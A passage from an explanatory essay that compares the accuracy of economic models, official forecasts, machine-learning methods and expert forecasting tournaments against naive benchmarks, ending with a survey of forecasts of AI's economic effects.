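James Stock and Mark Watson traced much of this failure to a change in how inflation behaves. They split inflation into a permanent part, which is predictable because it persists, and a temporary part, which is not. Most of the variation was permanent before the mid-1980s, but afterwards most of it was temporary. They also found that the gap between unemployment and its normal level helps to forecast inflation in recessions. So Atkeson and Ohanian's result is good evidence against using a Phillips curve for routine forecasts in a calm economy, but weaker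 evidence against using one when unemployment is far from normal.

### DSGE models against simpler rules

Edge and Gürkaynak tested the Smets–Wouters DSGE model on US data from 1992 to 2006. For each Greenbook in their sample, they re-estimated the model using only the data available at the time and forecast up to eight quarters ahead. They did the same with a Bayesian VAR. The DSGE model had the smallest errors for growth and inflation, except for inflation at very short horizons, where the Greenbook was more accurate.

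This win is not impressive, because the competing forecasts were poor. Edge and Gürkaynak also measured how much of the variation in inflation each forecast accounted for. For the current quarter, the share was 48 percent for the Greenbook, 17 percent for the VAR and 13 percent for the DSGE model. For the next quarter, the shares were 8, 3 and 0 percent. The DSGE model accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in growth at every horizon.

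A constant forecast, equal to the average over the whole period, did about as well as all three methods and often better. The constant had an unfair advantage because nobody could have known that average in 1992, but the comparison still shows that the other forecasts contained little information about which quarters would be above or below average. Six quarters ahead, the DSGE model's error for inflation was about 0.9 percentage points at an annual rate, so a forecast of 2 percent was compatible with inflation anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 3.8 percent.

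Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, ran a larger contest over nearly the same years. They added a simple autoregression (AR), which predicts a series from its own recent values, and a small VAR containing only growth, inflation and the interest rate. They estimated each method on the previous 20 years of data. They reported errors relative to the DSGE model's, and the table restates them relative to a random walk's.

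| Variable and horizon | DSGE | AR | Small VAR | Bayesian VAR, seven variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 1 quarter | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.51 |
| Inflation, 4 quarters | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 2.17 |
| Inflation, 8 quarters | 1.19 | 1.05 | 1.63 | 1.86 |
| Output growth, 1 quarter | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 1.42 |
| Output growth, 4 quarters | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| Output growth, 8 quarters | 0.69 | 0.73 | 1.10 | 0.77 |

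No method was the most accurate throughout. The DSGE model looks very good against a random walk at forecasting growth a year or two ahead, but the random walk is a weak benchmark there because unusually fast growth in one quarter seldom continues. The DSGE model's advantage over the autoregression for growth was not statistically significant. For inflation a year or two ahead, the autoregression was significantly more accurate than the DSGE model. The seven-variable Bayesian VAR did badly almost everywhere. Earlier studies had used this kind of VAR as the standard benchmark for DSGE models, so some of the DSGE model's good reputation came from being compared with a poor forecasting method.

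The results for inflation also depend on how much past data the models are estimated on. When Gürkaynak and colleagues used all past data instead of the latest 20 years, the autoregression's error two years ahead rose from 0.88 to 1.55 times the DSGE model's. This reversed the ranking for inflation, although they describe the two sets of results as qualitatively similar. The longer sample includes more of the high inflation of the 1970s, which probably made the autoregression's forecasts too high. This may also explain why Edge and Gürkaynak, who used all data since 1965, found that the DSGE model usually beat a random walk for inflation.

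The exact size of the reversal is uncertain because the published figures imply different random-walk errors in the two versions. For inflation four quarters ahead, the error is about 0.22 in one and 0.29 in the other. It should be the same in both, since a random walk has no parameters to estimate.

Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide were more favourable to DSGE models in their survey of forecasting with them, and proposed making the DSGE model the benchmark that other methods have to beat. Gürkaynak and colleagues disagree, because the best method changes with the variable, the horizon and the decade. According to Ca' Zorzi and colleagues, Del Negro and Schorfheide also found that DSGE models estimated on data from the high-inflation years forecast inflation poorly, unless economists tie the model's long-run inflation rate to a lower figure or add data on people's long-term expectations.

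### Exchange rates over six years

The best long-horizon results for theory come from real exchange rates, which adjust the price of a currency for the price levels at home and abroad. If a country's goods become expensive compared with those of its trading partners, economic theory predicts that its real exchange rate will eventually move back towards its long-run average, whereas a random walk predicts no such return.

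Ca' Zorzi and colleagues estimated a DSGE model of an open economy for the United States, the euro area, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and forecast exchange rates from 1995 to 2013. They also tried a much simpler rule, which uses only the prediction that the real exchange rate *q* returns to its past average and assumes that 5 percent of the remaining gap closes each quarter:

$$q^{\text{forecast}}_{t+h} = \bar q + 0.95^h\,(q_t - \bar q)$$

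Ca' Zorzi and colleagues took the speed of adjustment from earlier research on how slowly real exchange rates adjust, so they had to estimate only the average. At that speed, 29 percent of the original gap remains after 24 quarters. The table gives forecast errors six years ahead, relative to those of a random walk.

| Economy | Real rate, DSGE | Real rate, simple rule | Nominal rate, DSGE | Nominal rate, simple rule |
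|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Euro area | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| United Kingdom | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Canada | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Australia | 1.01 | 0.88 | 1.37 | 1.01 |

The DSGE model beat the random walk for real exchange rates in four of the five economies, although the Canadian result was not statistically significant. It did no better than the random walk one quarter ahead. Its advantage over the simple rule was also modest, given that its forecasts took almost half a year of computer time. The more detailed theory helped most with direction. Over six years, the DSGE model correctly predicted the direction of the dollar's real exchange rate 93 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the simple rule. For Australia, however, the DSGE model was right only 43 percent of the time.

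For nominal exchange rates, the ones people see at a currency exchange, the DSGE model's errors two years ahead were 1.00 to 1.28 times the random walk's. Ca' Zorzi and colleagues found that the main cause was poor forecasts of inflation at home and abroad. When they discarded those forecasts and assumed that the nominal rate would make the whole adjustment, the model's errors fell below the random walk's in most cases at long horizons.

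Six-year forecasts are hard to test. Ca' Zorzi and colleagues tested 53 for each currency, but most of these overlap, and the 19 years they cover contain only three separate six-year periods. A few large swings in the dollar could account for much of the result.

### Official and survey forecasts

Institutions combine models with recent news and judgement, which once gave them a clear advantage. Christina and David Romer found that the Greenbook forecast inflation very well up to eight quarters ahead during an earlier period when inflation swung widely. But David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip studied forecasts made since 1986 by Federal Reserve staff, the CBO, the US administration and two panels of private forecasters, and found large errors for growth, unemployment and inflation in all of them.

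Edge and Gürkaynak cite another study, which found that institutions' errors became smaller after the mid-1980s, but so did those of a random walk, and the institutions lost most of their advantage over it. A finance ministry that looked only at the size of the errors would have thought its forecasters were improving.

The Bank of England has a better recent record against naive rules. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, examined the inflation forecasts that the Bank published from 2014 to 2023. Two years ahead, the Bank missed by an average of 0.92 percentage points in the first half of that period, compared with 2.03 for a random walk and 1.34 for an autoregression. In the second half, which includes the inflation surge of 2022, its average miss was 3.06 points. That was still better than the random walk's 3.57, but about the same as the autoregression's 3.04. (These are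 average absolute errors, so large misses count for less than they do in an RMSE.)

At long horizons, the Bank's forecasts stayed close to its 2 percent target. This approach is much like the "return to 2.0" theory, which lost to "same as last year" in the four-year example at the start, but here it won. The Bank still made some very large errors, including one of 8.8 points in a two-year-ahead forecast. Each half of the sample has only 20 quarters, and in the second half the statistical significance of the Bank's advantage depends on how heavily the test penalises large errors.

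Outside forecasters did no better than the Bank. Coroneo compared the Bank with a Treasury survey of about 30 professional forecasters, using data from 2004 to 2023, and found almost no significant differences. This may be because they shared information and judgement, or because they made the same assumption about interest rates, since both may have relied on financial markets' expectations. An AI adviser should therefore not treat agreeing forecasts as independent evidence.

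### Recessions and other turning points

Forecasters mostly fail to predict recessions. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani studied growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters usually expected recession years to be weaker than others, but they greatly underestimated the fall in output until the year was almost over. Official and private forecasts were nearly identical and missed the same recessions. They also missed strong booms.

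US evidence covers a longer period. BNP Paribas examined the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular US poll now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and found that since 1968 its growth forecasts have had much larger errors in recessions. Most of those errors came from forecasts that were too optimistic, even for the next quarter. *Systematic errors in growth expectations over the business cycle* describes a study of the Greenbook by Tara Sinclair and colleagues, who found that its growth forecasts were too high in recessions and too low in expansions. These two biases cancel out when researchers ignore the state of the economy, so an average over many years can hide the errors made in recessions.

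Some missed recessions follow from asking for a single number. Suppose a recession occurs in one year out of eight, and a warning indicator catches 80 percent of recessions but also gives a false alarm in 20 percent of other years. When the indicator gives a warning, the chance of a recession is

$$\frac{0.125 \times 0.8}{0.125 \times 0.8 + 0.875 \times 0.2} = 0.36$$

If a recession has a 36 percent probability, and growth would be −2 percent in a recession and 2.5 percent otherwise, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is about 0.9 percent. A forecaster who publishes that figure will appear to have missed the recession if it comes, despite having accounted for the risk. A policymaker would learn more from the 36 percent probability. But this averaging can explain only part of forecasters' failure to predict recessions, because An and colleagues found that forecasts remained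 far too optimistic when the recession was already under way.

Edge and Gürkaynak compared forecasts made around the 2008 crisis by the DSGE model, the Bayesian VAR and the Blue Chip survey, a monthly poll of about 50 US banks, companies and consulting firms. A year ahead, the DSGE model and the survey made similar forecasts, and every method first missed the recession and then underestimated its severity. As each quarter came closer, the survey improved more than the models did. Its respondents could see monthly data and policy news, while the models received only revised figures for earlier quarters. Both models also predicted deeply negative interest rates because neither included a lower limit on them.

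The Smets–Wouters model also lacked a financial sector, so it could hardly have predicted a financial crisis. Del Negro, Schorfheide and Marc Giannoni later tested a DSGE model with financial frictions, using theory that economists had developed before 2008. Once they gave it data on the jump in borrowing costs in late 2008, it predicted a sharp contraction. This is one of the better results for theory, although the researchers chose the model after they knew what kind of crisis had occurred.

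*Macroeconomic forecasting during recessions and expansions in the US and the euro area* (Čapek, Chalmovianský and Reichel, 2026) tests 11 DSGE models and two Bayesian VARs. Simple models did well in stable periods and at short horizons. DSGE models with financial frictions, more detailed labour markets or a flexible inflation target improved forecasts in recessions. Adding special COVID shocks helped only temporarily. The VARs were best at forecasting interest rates, especially in expansions.

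Purely statistical models show the same pattern, so the advantage in recessions is not unique to economic theory. *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (2019) compares the performance from 1985 to 2011 of a simple autoregression and a more sophisticated statistical model that estimates quarterly growth from monthly data. Most of the evidence in favour of the sophisticated model came from a few recession quarters, especially during the 2008 crisis. In *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026), a standard vector autoregression held up well in stable periods, while models that summarised many series in a few common factors had clear advantages during the 2008 crisis and the COVID pandemic. One type of factor model, however, improved forecasts during COVID but did less well in 2008.

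To use a simple model in expansions and a richer one in recessions, a forecaster would have to know at the time which was under way, whereas these studies classify the quarters in hindsight. The committee that dates US recessions announced only in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. An adviser could instead run both kinds of model throughout and warn the policymaker when their forecasts start to diverge.

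Turning points in long-run trends are also hard to predict. Ten-year forecasts of productivity growth tend to follow the recent past. In the mid-1990s, US forecasters expected the slow growth of the previous two decades to continue, just before productivity accelerated. About ten years later, they expected the faster growth to last, just as it was ending. In reviews of its forecasting record, CBO lists changes in the productivity trend among the main sources of its errors, along with recessions and swings in oil prices. Trend-based forecasts will always miss such changes at first, and theory has rarely helped forecasters predict their timing.

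### Machine learning before and after COVID

Machine-learning methods can search hundreds of data series for patterns that a simple equation would miss. In *LGB+*, Goulet Coulombe (2026) tested several of these methods on US data from 2007 to 2019 and from 2021 or 2022 to early 2025. The benchmark was an autoregression with four past values, which is usually harder to beat than a random walk.

LGB+ builds a forecast in many small steps. At each step, it predicts the remaining error with a small decision tree and, separately, with a straight-line function of one variable, then keeps whichever does better on held-out data. The other methods in the table are a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth curves. The table shows errors relative to the autoregression, before and after COVID.

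| Variable and horizon | Random forest | LGB+ | Kernel ridge | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 1 quarter | 0.86 → 1.43 | 0.67 → 1.39 | 1.29 → 3.11 | 1.07 → 1.15 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters | 0.90 → 1.45 | 0.87 → 1.56 | 1.30 → 2.00 | 0.91 → 0.49 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter | 0.96 → 1.18 | 0.90 → 1.03 | 1.03 → 0.94 | 0.86 → 1.59 |
| Inflation, 4 quarters | 0.90 → 1.22 | 0.91 → 1.18 | 0.88 → 0.76 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
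| GDP growth, 4 quarters | 1.00 → 0.65 | 1.04 → 0.61 | 0.94 → 0.67 | 0.93 → 0.76 |

Before COVID, LGB+'s error in forecasting next quarter's unemployment was a third smaller than the autoregression's. Much of this gain came from simple, almost mechanical relations, such as the link between new claims for unemployment benefits and measured unemployment. After COVID, its error was 39 percent larger than the autoregression's. Most methods that had done well before COVID did poorly after it. Kernel ridge regression improved at forecasting inflation, from mediocre to the best of the machine-learning methods, but remained very poor at forecasting unemployment.

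Goulet Coulombe attributes part of the failure to false alarms. After the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022, some variables that had fallen before earlier recessions fell again, including the production of nondurable materials. No recession followed, but every forecast in the contest except the Survey of Professional Forecasters predicted one. The caution of the economists in that survey helped in this case, but they have also missed many real recessions.

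The survey's record was also mixed. It did very badly on next quarter's inflation after COVID, and worse than the autoregression on GDP growth one and two quarters ahead. Relative errors can also change because the benchmark changes. All the methods in the table beat the autoregression for GDP growth four quarters ahead after COVID, but that may reflect an unusually poor autoregression as much as better forecasts. The second period has at most 17 quarters, and only 13 for GDP and unemployment, because Goulet Coulombe left out the most distorted quarters after the pandemic. The results are therefore good evidence that a method that has forecast well can stop doing so, but they don't reliably show which method will do best next.

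In another recent contest, older statistical methods did far better than newer ones. *Macroeconomic Forecasting for the G7 countries under Uncertainty Shocks* (2025) reports forecasts of US unemployment 12 months ahead. Two kinds of VAR had RMSEs of 0.51 and 0.56, while two deep-learning methods, N-BEATS and N-HiTS, had RMSEs of 3.74 and 6.17. At 24 months the results were more mixed. One of the VARs had an RMSE of 1.69 and a method based on decision trees had 1.70, while N-HiTS had 2.60 and N-BEATS had 5.04. Contests that include LLMs also have the problem of contamination.

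### Revised data and untested policies

Statistical agencies revise figures for years after first publishing them. A backtest that uses today's version gives a model information that no forecaster had at the time, and the ranking of methods may depend on which version the tester treats as the truth. Coroneo notes that revisions seriously complicate forecasts of GDP growth but matter much less for inflation. Čapek, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues (2025) found in *Real‐Time Data, Revisions and the Predictive Ability of DSGE Models* that revisions also differ between the United States and the euro area. Edge and Gürkaynak used the original figures. Ca' Zorzi and colleagues used revised figures for all their methods, so their comparison treats the methods equally but does not recreate what a forecaster would have known.

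Small choices about data can also affect the results. The Smets–Wouters model forecasts output per person, so testers have to adjust for population. Edge and Gürkaynak discovered too late that the official population series had sharp jumps, because when a census found more people, statisticians added them all at once. They thought the jumps had probably made their two models' growth forecasts worse. Gürkaynak and colleagues used a corrected series, which made an important difference.

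Economists designed the Smets–Wouters model to fit data up to about 2004, so it has the benefit of hindsight when tested on earlier years, even if the test uses the data originally available. Gürkaynak and colleagues found that the model's inflation forecasts got worse relative to its competitors' towards the end of their sample, and suggest that losing this advantage may be the reason. Edge and Gürkaynak similarly say that the real test of newer DSGE models with a financial sector will be the first business cycle after their creation.

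These contests compare forecasts with what happened under the policies that governments and central banks chose, so even with perfect data they would answer only the baseline question. A forecast may also be wrong because it assumed the wrong policy. The Bank of England's main forecasts rely on market expectations of interest rates, which Coroneo shows have often been wrong. In 2010 and 2011 markets expected rate rises that did not come, and more recently they expected lower rates than the Bank set. An error in the resulting inflation forecast is not enough to tell whether the Bank misunderstood how interest rates affect inflation.

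Testers can separate some of these causes by giving a model the true values of its inputs, as Meese and Rogoff did. Ca' Zorzi and colleagues gave their DSGE model actual foreign output, inflation and interest rates. For the euro, the relative error of the nominal exchange rate six years ahead fell from 0.89 to 0.66. For the pound it rose slightly, from 1.11 to 1.16, and for the dollar from 0.78 to 0.90. Such a test comes closer to checking the relations inside a model, but it still covers only what actually happened. The European Central Bank could not learn from the euro result what would have happened to the exchange rate if it had set a different interest rate.

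## Forecasting tournaments with social scientists and other experts

Researchers usually compare economic models by testing them on past data (*backtesting*). This doesn't work for human experts, because an expert asked to "forecast" 2008 will remember the crash. Researchers instead run *forecasting tournaments*, in which many people answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. Organisers can also ask participants how they made their forecasts, and compare those who reasoned from theory with those who extended past data.

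### Foxes and hedgehogs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a tournament for almost 20 years and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions. A typical question offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of GDP growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent.

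Researchers often score such forecasts with the *Brier score*. This is the squared gap between the probability *f* that a forecaster gave to an event and the outcome *x*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = (f - x)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

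The Brier score rewards forecasters for distinguishing events that happen from events that don't, as well as for calibration. Suppose two out of ten governments fall. A forecaster who gave all ten a 20 percent chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. One who gave 60 percent to the two that fell and 10 percent to the rest gets a better score, 0.04.

Dan Gardner and Tetlock summarised the study's results in an essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat both the experts and the simple rules. Gardner and Tetlock think that an attentive reader of good newspapers can forecast politics and economics about as well as anyone, and that a doctorate or even a Nobel Prize adds very little.

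The experts' accuracy varied with their style of thinking. Tetlock called those who applied one big idea to many subjects "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and sources "foxes". Hedgehogs were more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible, and they did worse than random guessing. Foxes did better than guessing and sometimes narrowly beat the simple rules. Political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not explain the difference in accuracy.

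This is evidence against relying confidently on a single theory, but not against using theory, since foxes used theories too. It is also only a correlation. Hedgehogs, who prefer one big idea, may differ from foxes in other ways, so consulting more theories would not necessarily improve their forecasts.

Gardner and Tetlock acknowledge in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that when something really surprising happens, some hedgehog has usually predicted it. But hedgehogs also raise many false alarms, so a policymaker has to decide whether the occasional correct warning justifies the false alarms.

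### The Forecasting Collaborative

Tetlock's experts mostly judged which of a few outcomes would occur. In 2020 a large group of researchers set the harder task of forecasting month by month how American society would change. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) covered 12 measures. Six were life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for each of the two main parties, and political polarisation. The other six were explicit (openly stated) and implicit (measured by a reaction-time test) racial bias and stereotypes about gender and careers.

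In the first tournament, teams of scientists received monthly data for January 2017 to March 2020 and forecast the 12 months starting in May 2020. Six months later, the organisers supplied data up to September 2020. Teams could then revise their forecasts for the remaining six months, and new teams could join.

The Collaborative measured accuracy with the *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE). It divides the average size of the forecast errors by the average monthly change in the past data, which is the error a random walk would have made in those months:

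$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{average of } |y_t - \hat y_t| \text{ in the forecast months}}{\text{average of } |y_t - y_{t-1}| \text{ in the past months}}$$

A MASE above 1 is not necessarily a bad result, because the denominator comes from one-month-ahead errors made mostly before the pandemic. The Collaborative therefore also tested three naive benchmarks on the months the teams forecast: the historical mean, a random walk and a linear regression (a straight line fitted to past data).

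| | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Forecasts | 359 | 546 |
| Months ahead | 12 | 6 |
| Average MASE, easiest to hardest measure | 1.04 to 5.92 | 0.83 to 4.19 |
| Measures on which teams beat all three benchmarks | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Measures on which teams beat the benchmarks' average | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

In the first tournament, the teams were significantly more accurate than all three benchmarks only when forecasting explicit stereotypes about gender and careers. In the second, they succeeded on five measures, all of racial or gender bias, but their error for polarisation was about twice that of the straight line.

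Beating all three benchmarks is a strict standard, since nobody could have known in advance which of the three would do best. Comparing the scientists with the benchmarks' average is fairer, and by that standard they did reasonably well once they had data from the pandemic. But on polarisation, a government would have got a better forecast by extending the past trend in a straight line than by asking the scientists.

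The organisers also gave the same data to 802 members of the US public. Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than the public. The scientists did significantly better on life satisfaction, polarisation and the two gender measures, but not on the other eight measures. A separate Bayesian analysis found substantial evidence of an advantage only for life satisfaction.

The Collaborative also looked at how the teams had made their forecasts. In the first tournament, 51 percent of forecasts came from statistical models of the data, 42 percent from theory or intuition alone, and 7 percent from a combination. Forecasts that used data were more accurate in both tournaments, and forecasts without data were not significantly better on any measure. In the first tournament, only the forecasts that used data were significantly better than the public's, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

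This is some of the most direct evidence for preferring trend to theory in a baseline forecast. However, the Collaborative grouped theory with intuition. A scientist who guessed that isolation would make people unhappy was put in the same category as one who had worked out how unhappy it would make them, so the result is mostly evidence against forecasting without data.

Teams were also more accurate if they used simpler statistical models, if a member had published research on the topic, or if they had taken part in earlier tournaments. These advantages were small. All the strategies and team characteristics together explained only about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy, and publications explained less than 1 percent. A team's confidence in its forecast was unrelated to its accuracy. *The limits of expert judgment* (Grossmann, Hutcherson and Varnum, 2023) adds that the scientists were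 at least less confident than the public.

Newer data helped more. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average MASE of forecasts for November 2020 to April 2021 fell 22 percent, from 2.54 in the first tournament to 1.99 in the second. Teams that revised an old forecast did no better than newcomers who started from the same data.

### Predicting individual lives

Policymakers may also want to know which families will need help. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested how well anyone can predict this. Their Fragile Families Challenge used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them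 for the rest. The outcomes were the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or joined job training.

These events had already happened, but the organisers kept the answers secret until the end, so nobody could tailor a model to them. They scored each entry by how much it improved on always predicting the average *ȳ* of the families whose outcomes the teams had seen:

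$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average. The best of 160 entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Their typical errors were therefore √0.8, or 0.89, and √0.95, or 0.97, times the error from predicting the average. After 15 years of careful data collection, the best machine-learning models reduced the typical error by 3 to 11 percent.

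A benchmark with four variables did almost as well as the winners and better than many other entries. An expert on the subject chose the variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the same outcome, or something close to it, from when the child was nine.

A more sophisticated method would probably not have improved the predictions much with these data. The teams used very different techniques, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them did not substantially improve accuracy. The teams also predicted poorly for the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes. Results might differ for other outcomes or with government records. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether a complex model predicts better than a simple one in their own setting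 before paying for it.

### In defence of the experts

The pandemic was an unusual time to test social scientists. The Collaborative points out that theories developed in stable decades may fail in a once-in-a-century crisis. The timing of the errors supports this. In the first tournament, the average MASE was 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the last six, even though the later months were further ahead. Many measures had jumped in the spring of 2020 and then moved back towards their old levels.

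But the organisers had chosen these measures partly because theories linked them to infectious disease or social isolation. If those theories were useful for forecasting, the pandemic should have been a good time to use them. Social scientists might do better in normal years, but the naive benchmarks would also do better then.

The advantage of theory may also take more than a year to appear, as it did for real exchange rates. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers more accurately than non-specialists did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. Always forecasting the overall frequency of such changes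 would have scored about 0.08. On changes to national borders, however, specialists did no better than others (0.097 against 0.092).

The nuclear result is encouraging but fragile. There were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and just three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also warn that people tend to underestimate how quickly risk adds up. A 1 percent chance each year, independent of the years before, becomes a 63 percent chance over a century:

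$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} = 0.634$$

Another defence is that averages hide good forecasters. The Collaborative found that teams that were accurate in the odd-numbered months of the first tournament were usually accurate in the even-numbered months too, with a correlation of 0.88. But only one of the first tournament's top forecasters was among the winners of the second. Even when the Collaborative looked only at the five best forecasts for each measure, a straight line had smaller errors about half the time.

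A series of tournaments that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011 provides better evidence of lasting skill. Organisers called the top 2 percent of participants each year "superforecasters", and researchers led by Barbara Mellers found that these people kept forecasting well over several years of geopolitical questions. Policymakers can identify good forecasters by their past scores, which are a much better guide than their confidence or credentials.

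The objection most relevant to policy advice is that scientists build many of their theories to explain, not to predict. In the Cato Unbound debate, the economist John Cochrane accepts that big structural models forecast no better than simple correlations. But he argues that economists spend most of their time studying the effects of policies, and that asking one whether unemployment will fall next quarter is like asking a tornado researcher whether it will rain at the weekend. Cochrane thinks hedgehogs may do better than foxes on questions about policy effects, because a few firm principles keep an analyst from getting lost in detail.

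Cochrane's main example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. Friedman was right, but one success picked out afterwards is weak evidence. Gardner and Tetlock doubt the claim about hedgehogs and explain why it is hard to test. Governments rarely adopt exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind, so a forecaster whose prediction fails can say that its conditions were never met.

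A causal theory can be correct and useful even if it predicts almost nothing about individuals. Suppose that a tutoring programme raises pupils' grades by 0.2 points, half of all pupils take part at random, and grades have a standard deviation of 0.7. The programme's share of the variation in grades is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2^2}{0.7^2} = 0.02$$

Knowing exactly who took part in the programme and what it did would give an *R²* of 0.02. The Fragile Families entrants would have regarded that score as a failure, but an education minister might be delighted with the programme.

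Salganik and colleagues accept this as one way to reconcile their results with the more than 750 journal articles based on the same data. Alternatively, researchers may understand these families less well than they believed. Tournaments can't show which is true, because they test baseline forecasts. Experts who claim to know the effects of policies need a different test, such as predicting the results of experiments.

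### Forecasts of AI's economic effects

One large forecasting exercise bears directly on the choice between trend and theory, but its outcomes are not yet known. US output grew by about 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, and a trend-based forecast would put future growth near that rate. Theories of AI's effects lead to vastly different predictions. Daron Acemoglu's model, which adds up the tasks that AI can profitably take over, implies only about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. In other models, AI automates research as well as production, each speeds up the other, and growth keeps accelerating. Some economists have discussed growth of 30 percent a year.

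In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 to collect their forecasts. The institutions involved included the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

Participants first gave baseline forecasts that accounted for everything they expected, including progress in AI. They then forecast the same figures under three scenarios for AI's capabilities by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Participants had to judge for themselves how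 quickly businesses would adopt AI, because the scenarios describe only its capabilities.

The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth in US output, averaged over five years.

| Group | 2025–2029, baseline | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, baseline | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
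| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The baselines are close to the recent trend, although the economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress, including 14 percent for rapid progress. Their 2.5 percent forecast is still higher than eight of nine official and private forecasts for the same period, which were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected growth somewhat below the 1951 to 1973 average of 4.1 percent.

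The economists did more than extrapolate the trend. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected an ageing population, trade wars, or shortages of energy and chips to offset some of the gains. Their reasoning amounts to a theory of how economies absorb new technology, and it happens to predict growth near the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) says that the participants who expected the fastest growth relied on a different theory, in which AI leads to major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

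Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. A rough calculation, which treats medians as averages, suggests why the speed of progress matters so little to their growth forecasts. If they forecast average growth to 2029 of 2.5 percent overall, and 3.3 percent in a rapid-progress scenario that they give a 14 percent chance, they must expect about 2.4 percent otherwise. An economist who raised the chance of rapid progress to 50 percent would raise the overall forecast only to about 2.8 percent. The survey closed in February 2026, and participants might well give different probabilities now, but on these figures their growth forecasts would not have to change much.

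The expected effects on work are larger. In January 2025, 62.6 percent of American adults were working or looking for work. The economists' median forecast for 2050 was 58.3 percent in the baseline and 55.0 percent with rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for roughly half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or about 10 million jobs. They add that this estimate does not isolate AI's effect, because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways.

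The survey also asked policy-effect questions. The median economist expected a retraining programme for displaced workers to raise the share of adults in the labour force in 2030 by 0.5 percentage points, or by 1 point if AI progress is rapid. As with any policy-effect question, the 2030 figure alone will not show whether that forecast is right.

The growth forecasts will be easier to check, but the first results may be inconclusive. Only one of the three scenarios can come true, so nobody can score the forecasts for the other two. The ranges also overlap. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' uncertainty about growth to 2029, the middle 80 percent ran from 0.7 to 4.6 percent in the baseline and from 1.2 to 6.4 percent with rapid progress. The superforecasters' good record is of limited help because they earned it mostly on geopolitical questions, not on forecasts of economic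 growth over decades.

Growth well above 5 percent by 2029 would be strong evidence against extrapolating from the past. Growth of 2 or 3 percent would fit the past trend, the small effect Acemoglu predicts, and a large effect that arrives late. Forecasters would have to wait for the 2050 results to tell these apart.

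## What theories and AI models predict about the effects of policies

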